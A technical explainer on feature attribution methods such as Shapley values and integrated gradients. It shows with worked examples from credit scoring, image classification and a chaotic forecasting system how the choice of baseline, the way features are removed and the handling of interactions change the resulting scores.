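# How feature attributions depend on baselines, feature definitions and interactions

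## What a feature attribution is and what must be fixed before it can be computed

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature of a model's input contributed to one prediction. The features of a loan application might be the applicant's income, debts and repayment record, and the features of a photograph might be its pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a neural network that reads medical scans. Doctors who can see which part of a scan led to the network's recommendation can better allow for the network's weaknesses.

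Two of the best-known methods are Shapley values and integrated gradients. Both grew out of economics, where they divide a shared cost or profit among the people involved. Both return exact numbers, but those numbers depend on choices that the formulas don't specify.

### Four choices behind one score

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 520, and the applicant asks why it is so low.

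Explaining why a credit score of 520 is low requires choosing what to compare it with. Compared with the average applicant's 600, there are 80 points to explain. Compared with the 640 of applicants who just passed, there are 120, and a different part of the application may account for most of them. The baseline is the input, or distribution of inputs, that the applicant is compared with. American lenders face this choice because federal rules require them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons behind a low credit score, without preferring either. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

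The lender must also decide how to remove a feature. To learn what income contributed, the lender would like to see the score without it, but Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input. The lender therefore has to choose a replacement, such as the baseline's income or an average over the incomes of many past applicants. Some older methods instead retrain the model without the income field and compare the two scores. But the retrained model is a different function and may rely more on other fields to compensate, so the comparison partly measures the training procedure.

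The analyst must also decide what counts as one feature. Three years of monthly repayments can be treated as 36 features or as one called "repayment history". Images allow an even wider range of choices. LIME, an earlier method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, groups pixels into patches called superpixels and removes a patch by replacing it with the average of its neighbours. Lundberg and Lee write such a grouping as a function that turns a string of ones and zeros, one digit per feature, into a full input for the model. Computing any score requires a function of this kind.

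Features can also act jointly. Suppose the model adds 60 points for applicants who have both a steady job and a clean repayment record, and nothing for either alone. An applicant with neither misses out on 60 points because of the two features together. A list with one number per feature has no separate entry for the pair, so a rule is needed to divide the 60 points between the two features.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements between methods to such choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order.

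### The Shapley formula

Let f be the model: a function that takes n feature values and returns one number, such as a credit score or the score for the label "cat". Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the input to explain, b = (b₁, …, bₙ) the baseline, and N the set of all n features. For any set S of features, the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S count as present. The simplest version takes the features in S from the input and all the others from the baseline:

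v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N∖S})

With every feature present, v(N) is f(x), and with none present, v(∅) is f(b). The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in output when i joins the features in S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. If features switch from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in S switch before i. This happens in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders. With three features, i comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third. When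 i comes second, either of the other two features may be ahead of it, so each of those two cases has a weight of 1/6.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) use the name Baseline Shapley for the version that fills in absent features from a single baseline. Each value function yields its own Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, define v(S) as the expected output given the values of the features in S, which depends on the data distribution.

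An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. In practice, software samples some of the orders or sets and estimates the rest.

### The integrated gradients formula

Integrated gradients (IG) changes features gradually instead of switching them on and off. It works on models whose output has a gradient, which include most neural networks but not ensembles of decision trees. The gradient of f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ alone changes.

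The gradient at the input is not enough by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues show why with a one-feature function that rises in step with x from 0 to 1 and stays flat at 1 from there on. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that looked only there would give the feature no credit, although the output has risen from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1. IG instead collects gradients along the whole straight line from baseline to input:

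IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

Here α runs from 0 to 1. The point b + α(x − b) is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. In between, every feature has moved the same fraction of the way from its baseline value to its input value. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's total change. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, regardless of the number of features.

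### Four axioms and their history

Researchers compare attribution methods by the properties, or axioms, that they satisfy. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(b), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the model's output gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
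- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

Baseline Shapley and IG both satisfy all four axioms, so theorems that single out one of them need further conditions. Both methods give the same scores for a purely additive model. For example, if f is a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights wᵢ, both give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

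The axioms come from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and want to divide it fairly. Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value as a solution for these games in 1953. His original list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has only three axioms because one of them combines completeness and dummy: any group that includes everyone who makes a difference receives the whole payoff. Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968) extended the idea to games with so many players that no individual has any special significance, which economists were then using to model mass phenomena. Their book followed in 1974. In the literature on cost-sharing, the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley rules both divide the cost of a project among participants according to what each one demands of it.

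Computer scientists adopted the analogy, with the model in place of the cost function and features in place of participants. By 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were applying Shapley values to single predictions. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, a framework and software package. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all express an explanation as a constant plus one score for each feature present, and argued that Shapley values are the best choice for those scores. The same year, Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG, the counterpart of Aumann and Shapley's rule.

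A cooperative game specifies the payoff of every group of players, but a model has no built-in output for a subset of its features, such as income and debts without the repayment record. Whoever computes the attribution has to construct a value function that supplies this output, and the axioms guarantee sensible behaviour only relative to that function. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little for model explanation until someone has also justified the value function.

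### A first calculation

The simplest example with a joint effect is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). It represents the loan bonus for an applicant who earned it, where x₁ is the steady job, x₂ is the clean record, and an output of 1 corresponds to the full 60 points.

Baseline Shapley computes attributions from the value function v. With no feature present, v(∅) = 0·0 = 0. With one present, v({1}) = 1·0 = 0 and v({2}) = 0·1 = 0. With both, v({1, 2}) = 1·1 = 1. The features can join in two orders. Feature 1 adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its average contribution is 1/2. The same holds for feature 2.

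IG averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, which consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The gradient of x₁·x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line, so its average is 1/2. IG multiplies this average by the change in feature 1, which is 1, so feature 1 scores 1/2. By symmetry, feature 2 also scores 1/2.

The two methods agree here, and the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. But a second model, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, gets the same scores from both methods with the same input and baseline. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 lowers the product from 1 to 0, but lowers the average only from 1 to 1/2. If x₂ is at 0 instead, the same change has no effect on the product and still lowers the average by 1/2. The score of 1/2 is therefore the size of the change in the averaging model whenever one feature is switched, whatever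 the value of the other. In the product model, switching one feature changes the output by either 1 or 0, and 1/2 is the mean over the four possible switches.

### The model and the world

Each of those changes to x₁ is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) to distinguish this from observing that X has the value x. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same notation to neural networks, where do(v = v′) gives a variable v a new value v′ while all other external factors stay fixed.

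In the loan example, income can be changed in two places. Someone at the bank can type a higher income into the form, leave every other field alone and run the model again. Or the applicant can get a raise, which may help them pay off debts and avoid missed payments, so that several fields of their next application change together. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formalizes this distinction by using one set of symbols for the true features of a person or object and another for the inputs to the algorithm. Normally the two have the same values. Intervening on an input changes its value but not the true feature, so the model receives an income that the applicant does not have.

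So there are two causal systems: the model, in which inputs produce an output, and the world, in which income, debt and employment affect one another and together affect whether people repay. A feature can matter in one system and not in the other. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance separately for each. A feature is irrelevant to the model if one can write the prediction function without it. It is causally irrelevant in the world if setting the real quantity to any value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. A lender's model may ignore education, even if education helps people to earn and repay. It may also use the age of the applicant's car, which might have no effect on repayment. American credit rules concern the model here. The CFPB's commentary uses the car example, and requires the lender to name "age of automobile" if it was a principal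 reason for the refusal, even where its bearing on creditworthiness is unclear.

Researchers differ over how much causal knowledge an attribution requires. Sarpong and Commey warn that most methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that few users state these assumptions. Janzing and colleagues hold that it is enough to know that the inputs cause the output. Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear whether each claim concerns the model or the world. Predicting how the score would respond to a real raise requires assumptions about the applicant's life, but anyone with access to the model can find out how the score responds to a new number in the income field by running it.

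That access makes the model's causal structure unusually easy to study, and both formulas use it. Every v(S) in Baseline Shapley is the result of an intervention on the inputs, and every gradient in IG is the response to a very small one. But the formulas average these results into one number per feature, so two models that respond differently can get the same list, as the product and the average above show. One can also intervene on the intermediate steps a network computes, and research on causal abstraction examines when a simpler causal model matches them. The question is which baselines, ways of removing features, divisions into features and rules for joint effects, if any, give scores that show how the output and the steps leading to it change under intervention.

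## The baseline: the input a prediction is compared with

For the product model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), each feature has a score of 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0). The model is simple enough to show exactly how the scores change with the baseline.

Call the baseline (b₁, b₂). In Baseline Shapley the features can switch to their input values in two orders. If feature 1 switches first, the output goes from b₁b₂ to b₂, a change of (1 − b₁)b₂. If it switches second, the output goes from b₁ to 1, a change of 1 − b₁. The average of the two changes is

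φ₁ = (1 − b₁)(1 + b₂) / 2

IG gives the same formula. The gradient for feature 1 is x₂, which moves steadily from b₂ to 1 along the line and so averages (1 + b₂)/2. IG multiplies this by the change in feature 1, which is 1 − b₁. By symmetry, feature 2 scores (1 − b₂)(1 + b₁)/2. The two scores sum to 1 − b₁b₂, as completeness requires.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Sum |
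|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

In the loan example, feature 1 is the steady job and feature 2 is the clean record. If the baseline is someone with neither, each feature gets 30 of the applicant's 60 bonus points. If the baseline is someone with a clean record but no steady job, the job gets all 60. The output is 0 at all three baselines, so all three lists divide the same total.

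### Why a black baseline hides black pixels

With the baseline (0, 1), the clean record gets an attribution of zero only because the applicant and the baseline have the same record. But if the record were bad, the applicant would lose the whole bonus.

For every model, both IG and Baseline Shapley give a feature a score of zero when it equals its baseline value. IG multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is then zero. In Baseline Shapley, switching the feature from its baseline value to its actual value doesn't change the input, so every marginal contribution is zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature, although the dummy axiom guarantees that any feature the model ignores scores zero.

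For photographs the usual baseline is a black image, so black pixels always score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows IG scores for a photograph that a network correctly labels "killer whale", in which the black parts of the whale get no credit. A baseline of any other single colour would give zero to pixels of that colour instead. Pixels close to the baseline colour also tend to score near zero, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is small.

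Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient arrives with a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk, because the reading equals the baseline. This would be the right result if zero meant that the reading was missing, but the same number also stands for a real and alarming reading.

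### What different baselines treat as missing

The meaning of zero also depends on the preprocessing. In a column that codes four types of housing as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is one of the types. Standardising a column subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, so zero becomes the average. Many image networks first subtract an average colour from every pixel, so a pixel set to zero after this step is a shade of grey or brown, not black.

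A mean baseline sets every feature to its average over the data, so a missing feature is treated as typical. But the combination of averages may be an input that never occurs, such as an applicant who owns 0.4 of a house. In a nonlinear model, the output at the average input also generally differs from the average output, so the attributions don't add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. The mean is still the safer choice for some physical quantities. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values for networks that predict physical fields such as heat or flow, recommends it for permeability and density, which cannot be zero. In a comparison on two physical problems, zero and mean baselines had almost the same measured faithfulness, but their attributions may still have differed, since different attributions can do equally well on such a measure.

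Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline removes fine detail but keeps the rough layout. Edges and texture receive higher attributions than smooth areas, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when the image is blurred. A smooth blue sky would therefore score low even if the network relied on it. Blurring is also hard to apply to tables, because their columns usually have no natural neighbours.

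The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its own, so dark pixels become white and bright ones become black. No pixel can then match its baseline value, so the attributions no longer miss pixels of one particular colour. But the baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, in which the whale may still be easy to recognise. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains too much information about the original to represent missing information. In a table, the same rule can create an applicant with the most extreme value in every column.

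A random baseline can use uniform or Gaussian noise. Uniform noise treats every allowed value as equally likely, so a few pixels match the photograph by chance and get almost no credit. It also ignores that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Gaussian noise adds small random changes to the photograph. Each feature's baseline value is then as likely to be above its input value as below it by the same amount, so in a linear model every feature's score averages to zero over many draws.

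The last common choice is another case from the training data, such as a different photograph or a past applicant. A "missing" feature then takes the value it had in that case. This baseline is realistic, but the scores depend heavily on which case is chosen. The same whale would get quite different scores if the baseline were a photograph of a snowfield rather than one of a forest.

### Averaging over many baselines

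An obvious remedy is to use many baselines and average the scores. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this for IG:

EGᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) ]

The E stands for an average over random draws. Each draw picks a baseline b from a chosen distribution, usually the training data, and a random point α between 0 and 1 on the line from b to x. One gradient per draw is enough, because the average covers both the baselines and the lines. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this sum takes more draws to settle than with a single baseline. Baseline Shapley scores can be averaged in the same way, which is one form of marginal removal.

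Averaging over baselines lets a black pixel receive credit again, since most other photographs have a different colour in that spot. But it can also hide how the scores differ between baselines. Suppose the product model has two equally likely baselines, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first gives the scores 1 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 1. Their average is 1/2 and 1/2, the same as the scores from the single baseline (0, 0). A reader who sees only the averages can't tell whether each comparison split the credit evenly or gave all of it to one feature.

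Scores of opposite sign can also cancel when they are averaged over baselines. Suppose a model's output is x₁, the input is 0.5, and half the baselines are at 0 and half at 1. Feature 1 scores +0.5 against the baselines at 0 and −0.5 against those at 1, so its average score is zero even though nothing else affects the output. In any linear model, a feature whose value equals its average over the baselines gets an expected-gradients score of zero, just as a black pixel gets zero against a black baseline. Reporting the spread of the scores along with their average would reveal both problems.

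Using a distribution of baselines instead of a single one also changes what the scores explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers a bank that runs a forecasting model twice and wants to know why the second forecast differs from the first. If the first run is the baseline, the scores add up to the difference between the two forecasts. If the bank averages over many plausible earlier runs, the scores add up to the difference between the second forecast and an expected forecast, and that difference may have other causes.

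### Experiments on images and tables

In one of two early experiments comparing baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and scored the pixels using each type of baseline. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the output for the correct label fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, so the test may favour baselines that resemble whatever replaces the removed pixels. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the high-scoring area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

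They also warned against choosing a baseline because its picture looks convincing. In one demonstration, they altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit. Removing the corner confirmed that the trained network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, traced the digit and produced a picture closer to what people expect of an explanation.

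Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar removal test on tabular data. They used four attribution methods and five data sets, including card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending. No baseline was best in every case. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the maximum-distance baseline often did no better than random scores. Haug and colleagues suggest that this is because both produce rows unlike any real data. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines all did fairly well. To blur a table, the researchers had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results. They had also standardised the numerical columns, so a constant of zero would be the average of each one, and its success would be little evidence that zeros work well in raw data.

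### The Lorenz-63 study: two baselines, two questions

These experiments treat the baseline as a setting to tune, whereas Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, treat it as part of the question being asked. They studied the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from 1963 that is the classic example of chaos. Its state is three numbers, x, y and z, which trace a path with two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. Small changes in the state make little difference far out on a lobe, but near the middle they can determine which lobe the path visits next. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the state a short time ahead. Its forecasts were almost perfect, and they applied IG to it with two baselines.

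When the baseline was the average state, in the middle of the butterfly, the scores were roughly symmetric across the two lobes. With the same network and method but an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, scores were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe, where the states differ most from the baseline. "Neither picture is wrong", Higgs and colleagues write, because the first explains how a forecast differs from the forecast for the average state, and the second explains how it differs from the forecast for the extreme state.

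They also computed Shapley values with baselines drawn from real states close to each input. The pattern resembled the plain gradient's, with high scores for x and y near the middle, where small changes affect the forecast most. Nearby baselines therefore show how the forecast responds to small, realistic changes, but do little to explain why it differs from the forecast for a distant state.

The equations behind the study's data are known, which is rare in this field. Higgs and colleagues could therefore put the true equations in place of the network in formulas such as IG and compute the scores that a perfect forecaster would get. Even then, there was no single correct list of scores. Nearly all the methods closely matched the reference built with their own kind of formula, with correlations between the sizes of the scores of 0.86 to 0.99. Against references built with other kinds of formula,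 the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33. So knowing a mechanism completely doesn't settle which attribution of it is right. The same is true of baselines. The product model's formula is known, but the table above still has three different lists for it.

Higgs and colleagues take a practical example from a 2023 climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network calculates the world's average temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the network's output is 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans. With the year 2025 as the baseline, the scores are all small because they explain a difference of only 0.3°C. A climate scientist could reasonably want any of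 these three explanations.

### Is there a right baseline?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for a narrower choice. They advised users of IG to pick a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output and can be read as a division of the prediction itself, without mentioning the baseline. They saw that this condition is not enough, because someone can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant". The attributions could then reflect the peculiarities of the altered image. So they also asked for a baseline with no signal, such as a black image or pure noise.

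Requiring the output at the baseline to be near zero still leaves many baselines to choose from, and they can give very different scores. In the product model, the output is zero at every baseline where b₁ or b₂ is zero. Every baseline on the path from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (0, 1) therefore meets the requirement, but feature 1's score rises from 0 to 1 along that path. Requiring the baseline to contain "no signal" narrows the choice only if people agree on what a signal is, and a black pixel is a signal when it is part of a whale.

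Researchers also disagree about which output is neutral. Zero makes sense for the probability of a label, but no applicant has a credit score of zero. Haug and colleagues mention a proposal by Izzo and colleagues to use a point on the model's decision boundary, which for a lender would be the passing score. Hentschel (2026) argues in *Canonical Integrated Gradients* for the average outcome, because it is the best prediction for someone about whom nothing is known. For a classifier, this is the overall frequency of each class.

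Hentschel's method accepts that many inputs may have a neutral output, and averages IG over the real ones. It gives the most weight to cases in the data whose predictions are closest to neutral, then adjusts the weights so that their average prediction is exactly neutral. Hentschel illustrates it with the model f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is only 1. For the input (3, 0), where the output is 4, three reasonable choices give these scores:

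| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs (expected gradients) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs with neutral output | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

Using the average input as the baseline gives a larger total to explain, because its output is not neutral. The other two baselines give the same total as each other but divide it differently among the features. Inputs with an output of 2 have an average x₂ of about 0.44, so an x₂ of 0 is low among them, though it is exactly average among all inputs.

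On real data, Hentschel found that such differences shrink in overall rankings but persist in individual cases. For a model of house prices, the neutral baselines and expected gradients gave almost identical feature rankings across all houses, with a correlation of 0.996. But for roughly one house in six, the most important feature changed with the choice among neutral, average and training-data baselines. For small images of handwritten digits, neutral baselines and expected gradients gave the same top pixel in only about 55% of images. A black baseline differed much more, typically sharing only two or three of its top five pixels with the neutral ones. These disagreements matter most to someone asking about one decision, because overall rankings don't help them.

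Neutral baselines have a clear rationale, but they depend on the data as well as the model. If two banks use the same model and one has wealthier customers, their average scores differ, and so do the explanations they would give the same applicant, even though the model responds to that applicant's income in the same way at both banks.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the search for neutral outputs. They work on networks that find objects in photographs and return, for each object, a score for its class and the coordinates of a box around it. Such a network produces boxes and scores even for a completely black image, so there may be no input at which all these outputs are zero. Cui and Fan argue that looking for a near-zero output seemed to work only because researchers mostly applied IG to classifiers, whose last step pushes the probabilities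 of most labels close to zero. They think the user should choose the baseline input freely, take whatever output the model gives for it, and explain the difference between that output and the prediction.

Part of their case is that it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. Hentschel's method avoids this difficulty by searching among existing inputs, though close matches become harder to find as the number of outputs grows. They are still right that IG explains a difference between two outputs, and that neither output has to be zero or neutral for the attributions to sum correctly. But they also recommend black as the default for images, on the grounds that people and models perceive it as the absence of content. Their argument about outputs doesn't support this default, and the killer whale example is evidence against it. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines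 the reference among the model's predictions, so nobody has to choose a reference input by hand.

Others look for baselines near the input. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, use a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), IG with a zero baseline gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5, so feature 2 appears more important. At (4, 4), the scores are 10 and 6. Around both points, however, feature 1 has three times the weight of feature 2 in the model. With a baseline very close to the input, the scores would have this 3 to 1 ratio. For photographs, Yang and colleagues group the training images by the network's outputs and draw baselines from the photograph's group. They report better results than earlier methods on a large set of images, partly by a measure they designed.

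Whether the scores of 2.5 and 3.5 are misleading depends on what they should explain. They correctly account for the rise from 0 to 6, most of which happened where feature 2 had the larger weight. The nearby baseline describes the model's current response but leaves most of that rise unexplained. It can also bring back the problem that IG was meant to solve. In the one-feature example, where the output rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, any baseline between 1 and 2 gives the input x = 2 a score of zero. Yang and colleagues expect that a large enough sample of baselines will include some that are very different from the input. But when a photograph of a dog is compared mainly with images that get similar outputs, the scores explain little about why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

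### "Why this rather than that?"

The best defence of leaving the choice of baseline open is that explanations are comparisons. Someone who asks why a loan was refused usually wants to know why it was refused *rather than approved*, and comparing the application with a blank form doesn't answer that. Hentschel, too, accepts that accepted applications are the natural comparison for this question. On this view, three baselines can give three different lists without conflict, because each list comes from a different comparison.

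A small example shows how far this goes. Suppose a lender's model computes a score as 400 + 3 × income − 2 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 60 and owes 30, which gives a score of 520. Three other people each scored 640 and got a loan:

| Approved person | Income | Debt | Points the applicant lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
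| B | 90 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The model is linear, so Baseline Shapley and IG give the same attributions, and each row is a correct answer to "why did I score lower than this person?" But the applicant asked why the loan was refused rather than approved. Both methods need inputs to compare with the applicant's, and many inputs lead to approval, so someone has to choose among them. The lender could average over everyone with a loan, over those who barely passed, or over approved people who resemble the applicant. Each choice could change which reason comes first, and a lender who prefers to blame debt could pick a comparison like C.

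So the contrastive reading removes the arbitrariness only when the question specifies a particular input or group. The bank's two forecasts meet this condition, because the first run used a definite set of inputs, and so does the comparison of 2022 with 1850–1880. In the loan case, someone still has to choose the comparison, but as part of the question rather than the method. That is an improvement, because people can argue about which comparison is fair to the applicant, and regulators can set rules for it, whereas few could say whether a vector of zeros is fair. But this helps only if the lender states the comparison along with the scores.

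Even a precise question leaves open how to divide joint effects. Suppose someone asks why the applicant with a steady job and a clean record got the 60-point bonus when another with neither did not. Both inputs are fixed, but splitting the 60 points between the two features still requires a rule. The choice of rule doesn't matter in the comparison with person A, who differs from the applicant only in income. Completeness then assigns the whole 120-point gap to income, and that is exactly how much the applicant's score would rise if their income were changed to A's and everything else stayed the same.

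## Averaging over data: marginal, conditional and causal ways to remove a feature

When the applicant who scored 520 is compared with one particular person, that person's application supplies a value for every absent feature. More often the comparison is with applicants in general, whose average score is 600. To find out what income contributed, the lender must then fill in the debts and repayment record from many past applications. The lender could use all of them, use only those from people with the same income, or try to estimate what people's debts and repayment records would be if someone gave them that income.

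### Three value functions

Let X be a case drawn at random from the data. Marginal removal keeps the explained input's values for the features in S and takes all the others from X:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ]

If S contains only income, the lender copies the applicant's income into every past application, leaves the other fields as they are, and averages the model's outputs. This average does not account for any link between income and the other fields.

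Conditional removal averages only over cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here the lender looks only at past applicants with the same income. If people with high incomes miss fewer payments, the lender will see better repayment records when that income is high.

Causal removal, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed, uses Pearl's do-operator on the real features of people or objects:

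v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The causal average is the model's average output if someone gave people a given income and their other features changed as a result. Their debts might fall, but their age would stay the same, even if older people earn more. Computing this average requires a causal graph of the world, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

All three formulas give the average output when no feature is present and f(x) when all features are present, so the scores add up to the same total under each formula. Marginal and conditional removal are identical if the features are statistically independent. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

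The word "marginal" covers two procedures. The formula above draws all the absent features together from one case. Some software instead draws each absent feature from a different case, which also breaks the links among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with the model x₁·x₂, where the two features are both 1 in half the cases and both 0 in the rest. The average output is 1/2 under the first procedure and 1/4 under the second, so at the input (1, 1) each feature scores 1/4 under the first and 3/8 under the second.

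### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues compare marginal and conditional removal on the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which uses only one of two such features. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the attributions divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

Most of the calculation is the same for every way of removing features: v(∅) = 1/2, v({1}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Only v({2}), the output when x₂ alone counts as present, differs. Averaging over the two orders gives

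φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = 3/4 − v({2})/2

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})] = v({2})/2 − 1/4

Marginal removal takes x₁ from a random case, so v({2}) is 1/2. Conditional removal takes x₁ only from cases where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so v({2}) is 1. With causal removal, v({2}) depends on which feature causes the other. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1 as well, so v({2}) is 1. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, which is still 1 only half the time, so v({2}) is 1/2.

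| Way of removing features | v({2}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If a third factor causes both features, causal removal again gives 1/2 and 0. The model and data are the same in every row, and the model does not use x₂.

### Credit for features the model never reads

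Sundararajan and Najmi applied conditional removal directly to the training data, defining v(S) as the average output over the rows that match the input on every feature in S. In one of their examples, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature. Almost all rows have y = 1 or y = 2, equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare row, both features are 5 and the output is 25. No other row matches it on either feature, so whichever feature comes first receives the whole difference of 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 11.25.

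The same thing happens with any number of features if none of the input's values occurs elsewhere in the data. In each order, the first feature gets the entire attribution, so averaging over the orders gives all features equal scores, whatever the model does. This is a realistic problem because precise measurements rarely repeat.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress over a year. They used Lasso, a way of fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero. Of the ten features, the model used only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal still gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. If a tiny amount of noise were added to the data, conditional removal would give all ten features identical scores. Counting near matches as matches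 prevents this, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be to count.

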